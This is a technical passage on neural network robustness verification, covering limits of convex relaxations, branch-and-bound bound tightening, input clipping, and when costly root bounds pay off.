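On ACAS Xu, the simplest SDP halved the width of alpha-CROWN's output interval. Adding block constraints and propagated polytopes took much longer and gave a smaller further reduction. The shape of the triangle around each ReLU partly explains these diminishing returns. Relaxations also have limits on their precision that remain even when every hidden-layer bound is exact, and a verifier that has reached those limits gains nothing from tightening the bounds further.

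### The error around one neuron

For a neuron with bounds l < 0 < u, the triangle exceeds the ReLU's true output most at z = 0, where the error is

e = −lu/(u − l).

Halving both bounds halves the error e, so each halving removes half as much error as the last. Starting from [−4, 4], the first halving reduces e by 1 and the third by only 0.25.

The formula can be written as 1/e = 1/|l| + 1/u, so e is always smaller than both |l| and u, and the bound closer to zero matters most. With l = −100 and u = 1, e is 0.99. Raising l to −10 makes the interval 89% narrower but only lowers e to 0.91. (The error falls more at some other points, such as z = −5, where it drops from 0.94 to 0.45.) A large average reduction in width can therefore overstate how much the relaxation improves.

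Once a neuron is proven stable, tightening its bounds further changes nothing. In the two-neuron example, any upper bound on a₁ + a₂ below 2.5 proves the third neuron inactive, so the basic SDP's bound of 2.41 and the exact bound of 2 lead to the same conclusion. If the bias were −2.2 instead of −2.5, the exact bound would still prove the neuron inactive, but 2.41 would be too loose.

The benefit of crossing this threshold depends on what the verifier does next. A neuron with u = 0.01 has an error below 0.01, so proving it inactive barely tightens an LP. But it removes one binary variable from a MILP and leaves branch and bound with one fewer neuron to split.

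Returns fell quickly in the MNIST experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Moving from CROWN's bounds to alpha-CROWN's made 33 more neurons stable in 1.4 extra seconds of tightening, or about 24 neurons per second. Moving on to rolling-horizon MILPs made another 167 stable in 85 more seconds, or about two per second. The MILPs still saved time overall.

Repeating the same kind of tightening also eventually stops helping. When Shmuel and Katz allowed ten rounds of joint constraints instead of one, they settled three more queries, all from two of the six networks.

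Extra information about the pre-activations may also go unused. Chiu and colleagues give an example in which an ellipsoid constraint shrinks the set of possible pre-activations, but the upper line can't move because its slope stays at u/(u − l). The verifier must also change the slope to benefit from the smaller set.

### The single-neuron barrier

By 2019, several groups had built fast verifiers with seemingly different methods. CROWN and DeepPoly substituted linear bounds backwards through the network, while Wong and Kolter used Lagrange multipliers, as did Dvijotham and colleagues. All of these methods certified robustness only to perturbations much smaller than the smallest ones attacks could exploit. It was unclear whether the methods solved their relaxations too roughly or the relaxations were too loose.

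*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) puts these methods in one framework. Each method replaces an activation function with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound over the box of pre-activations. For a ReLU, the tightest such pair gives the triangle. No method in the framework can therefore give tighter bounds than an exact solution of the LP that uses the triangle for every ReLU.

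They also proved that Lagrange multipliers cannot get around this limit, even when a verifier applies them to the original network, with its exact activation functions, instead of to the relaxed one. Once the multipliers are fixed, each neuron separately contributes the minimum of a linear expression in z and a over its activation function's graph. A linear expression has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, which for a ReLU is the triangle. The best multipliers therefore give exactly the LP's bound. Dvijotham and colleagues had already proved this for ReLU networks, and Salman and colleagues extended it to sigmoid, tanh and max pooling with disjoint windows, among others.

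The theorem takes the hidden-layer bounds as given. Better bounds, for example from MILPs, shrink the triangles and so raise the limit but don't remove it. In the two-neuron example, the bounds of [−2, 2] on z₁ and z₂ are already exact, and the LP still allows a₁ + a₂ to reach 3.

The framework does not include SDPs, exact solvers, branch and bound, or relaxations that either treat several neurons jointly or combine a ReLU with the individual inputs to its weighted sum.

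### What exact LPs gained

Salman and colleagues compared three methods to find out how much this limit matters. LP-GREEDY bounds the hidden neurons and the output with Wong and Kolter's fast method, which doesn't need an LP solver. LP-LAST keeps the same hidden-layer bounds but solves the LP for the output exactly. LP-ALL also solves exact LPs for the bounds on every hidden neuron, which makes it the tightest method in the framework. The experiments required solving around 100 million LPs and took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster with 1,000 nodes.

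The first experiment measured certified error, the share of MNIST test images that a method cannot prove to be both correctly classified and robust. The table shows results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. A MILP solver with a one-hour limit gave upper and lower bounds on the true error.

| Training | Radius | LP-GREEDY | LP-ALL | MILP upper bound | MILP lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
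| Normal | 0.03 | 75.85% | 65.70% | 48.67% | 20.43% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 34.37% | 16.25% |
| For verification | 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% | 14.45% |
| For verification | 0.3 | 66.85% | 60.17% | 59.85% | 59.85% |

On the adversarially trained network, LP-ALL lowered the certified error by about 10 percentage points from LP-GREEDY's. This closed only 18% to 26% of the gap between LP-GREEDY's certified error and the true error, which is at most 34.37%. The range depends on where the true error lies between the two MILP bounds.

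The networks in the last two rows were trained to minimize an error bound computed with the same kind of relaxation. Their gaps are much smaller, and at radius 0.3 LP-ALL is within 0.4 percentage points of the exact answer. Triangles can therefore be nearly exact for networks trained this way. However, the radius-0.3 network is of little practical use because it misclassifies 39% of images even without any perturbation.

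Unlike the first experiment, the second included LP-LAST, so it can separate the effect of better hidden-layer bounds from that of solving the final LP exactly. Salman and colleagues searched for the largest radius that each method could certify, using ten images per network. The table gives the average radius in thousandths for fully connected MNIST networks. The fifth column shows how much larger LP-ALL's radius is than LP-LAST's, which is the gain from exact LPs in the hidden layers. The last column gives the smallest radius at which a gradient-based attack succeeded, so the true limit cannot be higher.

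| Hidden layers and training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | Gain from hidden-layer LPs | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100, normal | 14.2 | 15.1 | 15.8 | 5% | 28.1 |
| 2 of 100, adversarial | 41.7 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 0% | 81.2 |
| 2 of 100, for verification | 81.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0% | 118.1 |
| 9 of 100, normal | 11.4 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 19% | 31.4 |
| 9 of 100, adversarial | 19.4 | 21.1 | 25.4 | 20% | 94.6 |
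| 9 of 100, for verification | 68.3 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 3% | 103.9 |
| 9 of 500, normal | 12.6 | 13.3 | 16.8 | 27% | 45.8 |
| 9 of 500, adversarial | 20.8 | 22.0 | 28.5 | 30% | 129.5 |

The gain depends strongly on depth. With two hidden layers, only the second layer's bounds can improve, and the certified radius barely changes. With nine layers and normal or adversarial training, better hidden-layer bounds increase the radius by 19% to 30%, while solving the final LP exactly increases it by only 5% to 9%. For a deep network, solver time is therefore better used on the hidden neurons than on the output alone.

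To save time, the searches for LP-LAST and LP-ALL stopped at a precision of 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius, so small differences in the table mean little. A gain of 5% is about one step of the search, and a smaller improvement may appear as 0%.

Even the largest gains left most of the gap between LP-ALL's radius and the attack's. On the adversarially trained network with nine layers of 500 neurons, the attack's radius is still 4.5 times LP-ALL's. Some of that gap may exist because the attack missed smaller perturbations. LP-GREEDY is also a weaker starting point than alpha-CROWN, which optimizes its slopes, so exact LPs should help less in a verifier that already uses alpha-CROWN.

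On four convolutional CIFAR-10 architectures, better hidden-layer bounds added 3% to 8% to the certified radius. Training for verification gave these networks larger certified radii but did not consistently narrow the gap to the attack's radius. With LP-ALL, the median gap was 32% to 43% of the attack's radius after training for verification and 25% to 43% after adversarial training. The smaller gaps on MNIST therefore do not generalize.

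### A tighter relaxation instead of tighter bounds

A year later, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed that changing the relaxation could achieve more than solving the old one exactly. Their inequalities use the individual inputs to a neuron, and they prove that the upper limit on the neuron's output can be lower than the triangle's by an amount proportional to the number of inputs. They tested the inequalities in an LP and in a fast version that adjusts DeepPoly's upper lines without an LP solver. The table shows the number of images verified and the average time per image.

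| Network | DeepPoly | LP with triangles | Fast version of the new relaxation | LP with the new relaxation | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 259 (5.6 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 392 (57 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, trained for verification | 652 (7.4 s) | 743 (25 s) | 691 (16 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 (2.8 s) | 373 (38 s) | 390 (15 s) | 398 (105 s) | 482 |

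On the first network, solving a triangle LP for every neuron took 500 times as long as DeepPoly and verified only 48 more images. The fast version of the new relaxation took ten times as long as DeepPoly and verified 133 more. The triangle LP beat the fast version only on the network trained for verification, which fits the earlier finding that such training suits the triangle relaxation.

Even for a function as simple as the maximum of two numbers, choosing a different network cannot make the triangle relaxation exact on every input box. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that every ReLU network computing max(x₁, x₂) has some input box on which the relaxation gives inexact bounds.

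The simplest such network computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For inputs between 0 and 1, the pre-activation x₁ − x₂ has the exact range [−1, 1]. The triangle's upper side then gives

x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2,

which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. Tightening the hidden-layer bounds can't help, because they are exact. The relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues includes the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which immediately gives the exact maximum. The failure of the triangles is surprising because the function never decreases when an input grows, so evaluating it at two corners of any box gives its exact range.

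### The universal barrier

Multi-neuron relaxations improve on the triangle relaxation by constraining several neurons at once. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev asked what such a relaxation could achieve with unlimited resources. The tightest relaxation that uses only linear constraints within single layers starts from the polytope of values that may enter a layer. It computes the convex hull of all the layer's input-output pairs, then passes the resulting polytope to the next layer.

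Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer with two neurons:

a₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and a₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The output is y = |a₁ − 1| + |a₂ − 1|. The second layer computes it with four ReLUs, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t).

If both first-layer neurons are on, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If only one is on, the sum can reach 2. The reachable pairs (a₁, a₂) therefore form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that continue along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). In the triangle, y = 2 − a₁ − a₂ ≥ 1. On either segment, one neuron is zero and contributes 1 to y, so the true minimum of y is 1.

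Any convex set that contains the reachable points (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where y = 0, so no facet can cut off the midpoint without cutting off at least one of them. The layerwise bound is therefore at most 0, and since ReLU outputs are never negative, it is exactly 0.

Interval arithmetic gives the same lower bound of 0. It also finds the exact range of every hidden neuron, which is [−3, 2] in the first layer and [−1, 1] in the second, so these bounds cannot be tightened. In this network, computing the exact convex hull of every layer does not improve the output's lower bound.

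The basic SDP doesn't help here either. Averaging the matrices ξξᵀ for the inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) and replacing the second layer's post-activations with zeros gives a matrix that satisfies every constraint of the basic SDP, including the hidden-layer bounds, and has y = 0. The coupled SDP excludes this matrix. For the neurons with pre-activations a₁ − 1 and 1 − a₁, it requires the product of the amounts by which the post-activations exceed the pre-activations to be nonnegative, but here the product is −1. Excluding this matrix doesn't show how close to 1 the coupled bound would come.

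### Why more layers do not remove the barrier

The general proof splits a network into a first part f₁ and a second part f₂. A sound relaxation of f₂ must allow every point in the polytope computed for f₁'s outputs, because its constraints don't specify which of those points f₁ can produce. Constraints on later layers therefore never remove points from an earlier layer's polytope. Since this polytope contains the convex hull of f₁'s outputs, the lower bound can't exceed the minimum of f₂ over that hull. The relaxation therefore fails for any f₂ whose minimum over the hull is at a point f₁ never produces.

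Multiplying the output weights by a constant makes the error as large as desired, but this alone means little because it also widens the true output range. Mao, Zhang and Vechev also construct networks whose computed interval is wider than the true one by any chosen factor.

A relaxation could instead compute the exact convex hull over several consecutive layers. If it spans the whole network, its bounds are exact by definition. But if it spans any fixed fraction below 100% of the layers, arbitrarily large errors are still possible. To prove this, one inserts layers between f₁ and f₂ that copy their inputs, until no group of jointly treated layers reaches from f₁ to f₂. The results also hold for sigmoid and tanh, and all the proofs have formal versions in the proof checker Lean.

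The theorems show that difficult networks exist, but not that trained networks are usually difficult. Someone who builds a network to defeat a relaxation can place the minimum of f₂ exactly where it makes the bound loosest, but nothing in ordinary training favors that placement. A verifier also doesn't need an exact bound. If the example's query were whether y + 0.5 is positive, the bound of 0 on y would be enough to prove that it is.

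Approximately tight bounds are also much easier to achieve than exact ones. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any chosen error, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are within that error of the function's true range. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a network with reasonable size and accuracy.

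### Rewriting the network or splitting the input

For the layerwise hull, unlike for triangles, a suitable network always exists. If the original output y has the exact range [m, n], one can add a layer that computes

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This leaves the output unchanged for every input in the region. The difference between the two ReLUs always lies between 0 and n − m. Because this is a linear constraint on two neurons in the same layer, the convex hull preserves it, and the new output's bounds are exactly m and n, however loose the earlier layers' bounds were. In the example, m = 1 and n = 2. But the construction needs the exact range in advance, which is what the verifier is meant to compute. It is therefore a result about which functions allow exact bounds, and Mao, Zhang and Vechev do not offer it as an algorithm.

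The input region can be split without knowing the answer in advance. The layerwise hull is exact on any part of the region whose image is a convex polytope after every layer, because the hull then adds no points. A finite number of parts is always enough, since each ReLU is linear once the sign of its input is fixed.

The example needs only three parts. Where the second neuron is off, a₂ = 0, so y is at least 1. Where the second is on and the first is off, a₁ = 0, and y is again at least 1. Where both are on, a₁ and a₂ are each at most 1, so all four neurons in the second layer are stable and y = 3 + 2x₁, which is at least 1. Even separate triangles give the exact minimum in each part. The verifier doesn't have to recompute the second layer's bounds after the split, because the minimum depends only on the triangles' lower sides, which are the same for any bounds.

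Tighter relaxations can reduce the number of parts. For a network that computes the maximum of d inputs by comparing them one after another, the layerwise hull is exact without splitting, while a single-neuron relaxation needs 2ᵈ⁻¹ parts to guarantee exact bounds. With ten inputs, that is 512 parts instead of one. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that the layerwise hull never needs more parts in the worst case than the single-neuron relaxation. Their comparison counts a part as finished under the single-neuron relaxation only when every neuron in it is stable. A practical verifier can stop as soon as it proves the property, often with many neurons still unstable, so the saving may be much smaller.

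## When to compute tight bounds in branch and bound

Complete verifiers can compute hidden-layer bounds once at the root, again in every subproblem, or only for selected neurons during the search. The right choice depends on how many subproblems use the bounds and how much the bounds shrink the search.

### One run of the search

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier exact verifiers, including Reluplex, are versions of the same branch-and-bound loop. The verifier takes a subproblem from a list, splits it, and puts back every part that remains undecided after computing bounds. It repeats this until the list is empty or it finds a counterexample.

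In the two-neuron example, triangles at the root give z₃ an upper bound of 0.5 and the output, 0.4 − a₃, a lower bound of −0.1. The third neuron's upper line is a₃ ≤ (a₁ + a₂)/6. The root bound is inconclusive, so the verifier splits on the sign of z₁. Where z₁ ≤ 0, a₁ + a₂ is at most 2 and the output is at least 0.067, so that part is verified. Where z₁ ≥ 0, the triangle around the second neuron still allows a₁ + a₂ to reach 3, so the verifier splits again on the sign of z₂. Both resulting parts have a lower bound of 0.067, so the search ends after four subproblems.

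This run used the root's bounds on z₃ throughout. Recomputing them after the first split would have saved no work in either part. Where z₁ ≤ 0, the new upper bound of −0.5 would prove the third neuron inactive and raise the output bound from 0.067 to 0.4, but 0.067 was already enough. Where z₁ ≥ 0, the upper bound would stay at 0.5. By contrast, the SDP bound on z₃ at the root makes all four subproblems unnecessary.

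### Why costly bounds belong at the root

A bound proved at the root is valid in every subproblem, because each subproblem contains only some of the root's inputs and a neuron's maximum over a subset cannot exceed its maximum over the whole set. A bound proved inside a subproblem is valid only there and in any parts the verifier later splits it into.

This makes the root the natural place to run slow methods. One minute of tightening there adds only 60 microseconds per subproblem if the search has a million subproblems. Polytope propagation with SDPs takes roughly 42 minutes of solver time on an ACAS Xu network, which is too long to repeat after every split. Shmuel and Katz computed their joint constraints only once, before the search started.

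The facets of a root polytope also remain valid in every subproblem, so a verifier could pass them to the search as cutting planes, along with the bounds on single neurons. Cutting planes are extra linear inequalities that tighten the relaxation, and alpha-beta-CROWN can already use them.

Root bounds become less useful as the search goes deeper, especially when the verifier splits the input region, because even a fast method can compute tight bounds over a smaller box. In the two-neuron example, the root SDP bounds a₁ + a₂ by 2.41, but over the quarter of the box where x₁ ≥ 0.5, triangles alone give 2.4. Splitting on a neuron leaves the input box unchanged, and Bunel and colleagues note that such a split may not tighten the bounds on layers before that neuron. Root bounds that take a lot of computation should stay useful longest in networks with many inputs, where verifiers usually split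 on neurons. With either kind of split, the verifier should intersect the inherited bounds with any new ones.

### Updating the bounds after every split

Bunel and colleagues tested what happens when a verifier solves LPs for all the hidden-layer bounds again in each subproblem. On small networks this worked well. Their method reluBaB uses the same relaxation and the same kind of split as an earlier verifier called Planet, but rebuilds every bound after each split. It solved far more of the 188 ACAS Xu properties than Planet did, although it needed 1.69 seconds per subproblem and Planet only 0.0015. (The two programs also use different LP solvers and programming languages.)

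By contrast, reluBaB solved none of the properties that Bunel and colleagues tested on a convolutional MNIST network with 1,226 ReLUs. They had selected properties that a MILP solver could settle within 100 seconds and gave reluBaB the same limit. An LP for this network takes about 0.17 seconds, and 442 neurons lie beyond the first layer, so one full update could take up to 150 seconds, and the verifier might not have finished even one subproblem. The most successful method on these properties, BaBSR, used only fast hidden-layer bounds and put more effort into choosing which neuron to split.

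An intermediate method beat both extremes, reluBaB and BaBSR, on a third set of networks, which Bunel and colleagues built so that neurons in the same layer were highly correlated. After each split, this method solved LPs only for the layer just before the split neuron and used fast bounds for the rest. A MILP solver beat all three methods on these small networks. Bunel and colleagues concluded that the gain is not proportional to the number of bounds a verifier updates.

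### Why beta-CROWN usually keeps the root's bounds

Beta-CROWN replaces the LPs of this early work with linear bound propagation on a GPU. It adds each split constraint to the backward substitution with a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0. If a subproblem requires z ≤ 0, then −βz is nonnegative there, so adding it to an upper bound keeps the bound valid. Beta-CROWN adjusts the multipliers and alpha-CROWN's slopes together by gradient steps.

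The same technique could tighten the bounds on hidden neurons in every subproblem, but Zhou and colleagues note that hidden neurons usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, and each needs its own bounds. Existing implementations therefore compute the hidden-layer bounds once, for example with alpha-CROWN, and then optimize only the output bound. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons in total, Zhou and colleagues report that propagating all the bounds again can take ten seconds per subproblem.

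Reusing the hidden-layer bounds computed at the root keeps each subproblem fast, but those bounds don't reflect any constraints added since. For example, after a branch fixes one neuron as off, the verifier may still use a range for another neuron that was computed when the first could have been on.

### Shrinking the input box

Clip-and-Verify updates the hidden-layer bounds without a new backward pass for each neuron, using linear inequalities that the search produces anyway. If a split requires z ≤ 0 and linear bound propagation has already stored a lower bound gᵀx + h ≤ z, every input in the subproblem satisfies gᵀx + h ≤ 0. The output bound gives an inequality of the same form. If the verifier has proved f(x) ≥ gᵀx + h, the property already holds wherever gᵀx + h > 0, so only inputs with gᵀx + h ≤ 0 still need checking.

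Relaxed clipping fits the smallest box around the remaining inputs. For an input xᵢ with gᵢ > 0, it gives the other inputs the values in the box that make the rest of the sum as small as possible, then solves for xᵢ:

xᵢ ≤ −(h + minimum of Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼxⱼ)/gᵢ.

If gᵢ is negative, the right-hand side is a lower limit on xᵢ instead. With several inequalities, the verifier applies each one separately and keeps the tightest limits. If a variable's lower limit exceeds its upper limit, no input remains and the subproblem is finished.

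The verifier then evaluates the stored linear bounds of all hidden neurons over the smaller box. This takes 0.3 seconds on the network for which full propagation can take ten seconds per subproblem.

In the two-neuron example, the root's linear bound on the output is 0.4 − (x₁ + 2)/6, which is positive whenever x₁ < 0.4. Clipping therefore shrinks the range of x₁ from [−1, 1] to [0.4, 1]. Both z₁ and z₂ now have the range [−0.6, 2], and their new triangles give

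a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.54x₁ + 0.92 ≤ 2.46.

This is below 2.5, so the third neuron is inactive and the verifier settles the query without a split. It must run bound propagation again, because the stored line for z₃ still allows 0.5 at x₁ = 1, but a search that splits the input region runs a new pass in every subproblem anyway.

### Tightening one neuron directly

A box around the remaining inputs usually includes some inputs that violate the inequality. Complete clipping excludes those inputs by maximizing or minimizing a neuron's stored linear bound over the original box while enforcing the inequality. With one inequality, this linear program reduces to a problem with one unknown, the inequality's multiplier β.

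Zhou and colleagues work through a case with x₁ in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1], where

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7.

At the root, z₂ can reach 5. Now consider the subproblem where z₁ ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, z₂ is at most

z₂ − βz₁ = (5 − β)x₁ + (7β − 1)x₂ − 7 − 6β.

For a fixed β, the maximum over the box is easy to find because each input is at one end of its range. It equals 5 − 22β up to β = 1/7, then 2 − β up to β = 5, and 2β − 13 after that. It is smallest at β = 5, which gives z₂ ≤ −3, the exact maximum in this subproblem. Relaxed clipping gives a looser bound of −2.71.

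The slope can only change where the coefficient of some input changes sign. With n inputs there are at most n such points, and the algorithm sorts them and finds the one where the slope turns from negative to positive. This takes O(n log n) operations. With several inequalities, the algorithm optimizes one multiplier at a time while holding the others fixed. The resulting bound is always valid but may not be optimal.

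The property in this example is that a₁ − a₂ is never negative. With the second neuron inactive, the output equals a₁, so the subproblem is finished. Zhou and colleagues report a lower bound of only −2 after relaxed clipping, but that is because they fix the slope of the first neuron's lower line at 1. A slope of 0 gives the required bound of 0, so alpha-CROWN could finish the subproblem after either kind of clipping. (The full query is false, since the input (2, 1) gives an output of −1.)

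The special-purpose algorithm is much faster than a general LP solver. On one ACAS Xu query, a round of clipping took 0.0028 seconds on average, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi limited to ten simplex iterations. The average errors were similar, at 0.00085 for clipping and 0.0007 for Gurobi. Even a single Gurobi iteration took 2.08 seconds, because most of the time goes into preparing the problem.

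### Fewer subproblems, but not always less time

The table shows how many subproblems alpha-beta-CROWN visited on three benchmarks where it splits the input region, with the total time for the verified queries in brackets. Here, relaxed clipping runs after each split so that both halves can use the inequality from their parent subproblem.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
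|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers (lsnc) | 142.3 million (115 s) | 66.4 million (98 s) | 5.3 million (84 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 million (281 s) | 2.56 million (150 s) | 1.53 million (169 s) |
| Networks in computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.44 million (1,581 s) | 2.30 million (1,166 s) | 2.14 million (2,846 s) |

The largest reduction in subproblems was 96%, on the controller benchmark, but the time there fell by only 27%. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer than no clipping. Relaxed clipping saved time on all three benchmarks.

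The benefit of complete clipping varies widely between queries, which averages don't show. On the easier ACAS Xu queries, it halved the number of subproblems but raised the average time from 1.03 to 1.10 seconds. On one hard query, it cut the time from 19.2 to 3.6 seconds. Another, which alpha-beta-CROWN could not settle within the limit of about two minutes, took 6.9 seconds. The gain can be greater on very large searches. For a quadrotor controller that alpha-beta-CROWN failed to verify in three days, relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22.

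When a verifier splits on neurons, it can limit complete clipping to the neurons that seem most important. Zhou and colleagues rank them with part of the BaBSR score. On a TinyImageNet classifier, refining the top 20 neurons in each layer took 15.1 seconds per query and 342 subproblems. Refining all neurons reduced the subproblems to 278 but took 22.7 seconds. Refining 20 random neurons per layer took 18.1 seconds, so the ranking helped. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, refining 20 neurons per layer settled two more queries than refining none, in almost the same average time, while refining all neurons doubled the time.

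The controller benchmark again behaved differently. In a separate test, the total time fell steadily from 13.4 to 7.7 seconds as the share of refined neurons rose from 0% to 100%. Therefore, no fixed number of neurons to refine is best for every network.

### Using the output condition

INVPROP, which Kotha, Brix and colleagues introduced in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), also uses the property to tighten hidden neurons. To prove f(x) > 0, a verifier only has to rule out inputs with f(x) ≤ 0. It can therefore bound each hidden neuron over those inputs alone. For any γ ≥ 0, such an input satisfies

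z ≥ z + γf(x),

and linear bound propagation can find a lower bound on the right-hand side. The substitution starts from the output, so information from later layers can tighten an earlier one. The tighter bounds then improve the relaxation of f, and the verifier can repeat the process.

For the first neuron in the two-neuron example, the root's linear bound on the output gives

z₁ + γf(x) ≥ x₁ + x₂ + γ(0.4 − (x₁ + 2)/6).

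With γ = 6, the right-hand side is x₂ + 0.4, so z₁ is at least −0.6 instead of −2. Clipping found the same bound because both methods used the same line for the output. INVPROP can also optimize the slopes separately for each hidden neuron, which may give tighter bounds but requires a new backward substitution for each neuron.

Bounds that use the output condition hold only for possible counterexamples. They can exclude values that the network reaches on other inputs, so they are not sound hidden-layer bounds in the usual sense, and a verifier must not reuse them for a different property. The same restriction applies to clipping with the output bound.

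### What the leading tools use

Verifiers in the annual competition also rely on fast bounds and many subproblems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound, as they did the year before. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, scored 2,344 points. It uses alpha-CROWN to optimize hidden-layer and output bounds jointly, then uses beta-CROWN and cutting planes during the search. For smaller networks, it can instead pass alpha-CROWN's hidden-layer bounds to a MILP solver.

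Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. It combines several fast bounding methods, including slope optimization in the style of alpha-CROWN, with MILPs and a search on the GPU. Third-place PyRAT encloses each layer's possible values in zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes that it can propagate exactly through affine layers. Fourth-place NeuralSAT combines bounds from a relaxation with clause learning, a technique from logic solvers that records why a combination of splits failed.

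None of the teams mentions SDPs in its tool description. SDPs are also absent from the descriptions of the seven ranked tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, had Clip-and-Verify as its new feature.

The rules partly explain the absence of SDPs. The 186 ACAS Xu queries in the 2026 competition had a combined limit of six hours, or about two minutes each, which is far too short for SDP propagation. The organizers also run each query separately, so a tool gets no credit for computing reusable bounds. Ladner and colleagues list a batch mode among their ideas for future competitions. The results show that SDPs are a poor choice for single queries with short limits, but the competition doesn't cover the case where a user runs many queries on one network and one input region.

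The competition results also show that many queries can be settled without branch and bound. An entry called SuperSimple looks for a counterexample by gradient descent, then runs CROWN and alpha-CROWN once each and stops if both fail. It proved 544 properties and found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,982 and 1,182 for alpha-beta-CROWN, even though it ran without a GPU and took part in only 17 of the 24 main benchmarks. It also gave 14 answers that the organizers counted as incorrect. Tighter hidden-layer bounds would be unnecessary for the queries that such a tool settles.

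At the other extreme, in a test of six image classifiers that had undergone certified training, alpha-beta-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. Queries like these are better candidates for root bounds that are slow to compute.

### A break-even rule

Let T be the time spent on tightening at the root. Without it, the search visits N₀ subproblems, and with it, N₁. If each subproblem takes time t, tightening saves time on a single query when

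T < (N₀ − N₁)t.

If later queries can reuse the bounds, the time saved on those queries counts too. For q similar queries, the right-hand side becomes q(N₀ − N₁)t. Tighter bounds can also change the time per subproblem, for example by removing stable neurons. In that case, N₀t₀ − N₁t₁ replaces (N₀ − N₁)t, where t₀ and t₁ are the times per subproblem without and with tightening.

Repeated tightening follows a slightly different rule because the time it takes grows with the number of subproblems. If it raises the time per subproblem from t₀ to t₁, it has to remove more than a fraction 1 − t₀/t₁ of the subproblems to save time overall. The next table applies this rule to complete clipping. Its times per subproblem are the total times reported by Zhou and colleagues divided by the number of subproblems.

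| Benchmark | Time per subproblem, no clipping | Time per subproblem, complete clipping | Reduction needed | Reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 0.8 µs | 15.8 µs | 95% | 96% |
| ACAS Xu | 39 µs | 110 µs | 64% | 79% |
| nn4sys | 356 µs | 1,329 µs | 73% | 52% |

The 96% reduction on the controller benchmark was only just enough to offset the time spent computing tight bounds. Subproblems there take so little time that the time added by almost any extra work is hard to recover.

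The best choice of root bounds depends on how many queries reuse them, as an invented example shows. Suppose a search with alpha-CROWN's bounds visits 40,000 subproblems at two milliseconds each. Tightening a late layer with LPs takes 30 seconds and reduces the search to 20,000 subproblems. SDP propagation takes 600 seconds and reduces it to 10,000. The table gives the total time for different numbers of queries that share bounds.

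| Queries | No tightening | LPs | SDPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 s | 70 s | 620 s |
| 10 | 800 s | 430 s | 800 s |
| 30 | 2,400 s | 1,230 s | 1,200 s |
| 100 | 8,000 s | 4,030 s | 2,600 s |

The LPs already save time on the first query. The SDPs take ten queries to break even against no tightening and 29 to overtake the LPs. A slow method should always be compared with the best faster one, which may already remove most of the subproblems. The search also has to be long enough for the slow method to be worth running. If it visited a million subproblems and the SDPs still removed three quarters of them, they would save 1,500 seconds on a single query.

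A verifier can reuse hidden-layer bounds only if the network is the same and the new input region lies inside the one for which it computed them, but the property can change. For example, a ten-class classifier gives nine queries per image, one for each rival class, and all nine can share the bounds. A controller may also have many safety properties over one fixed set of states. A new image usually needs new bounds, and so does a retrained network, except on layers before the first changed weight.

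The rule measures only time, but some queries never finish without better bounds. If the search reaches its limit, N₀ is unknown and the saving could be much larger than the limit suggests, so the user has to decide how much an answer is worth.

### A pilot before a large run

Nobody can reliably predict N₁ from the bounds alone. Each ReLU neuron proved stable halves the number of on-off patterns that a search must consider in the worst case, but real searches skip most patterns anyway. Measuring the saving on a few queries is safer.

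1. Run a counterexample search and alpha-CROWN on all the queries, and set aside those that they settle. Choose perhaps ten of the rest at random, and add one or two that are known to be hard.
2. Count the unstable neurons in each layer, and note how many have a bound close to zero. These are the easiest to prove stable.
3. Run branch and bound on the chosen queries with a fixed time limit. Record the number of subproblems and the average time for each.
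4. Choose one late layer with many unstable neurons and tighten its bounds, first with LPs and then, if time allows, with SDPs. Record the time and the number of neurons that become stable.
5. Repeat the search with the new bounds and the same settings, and count the subproblems again.

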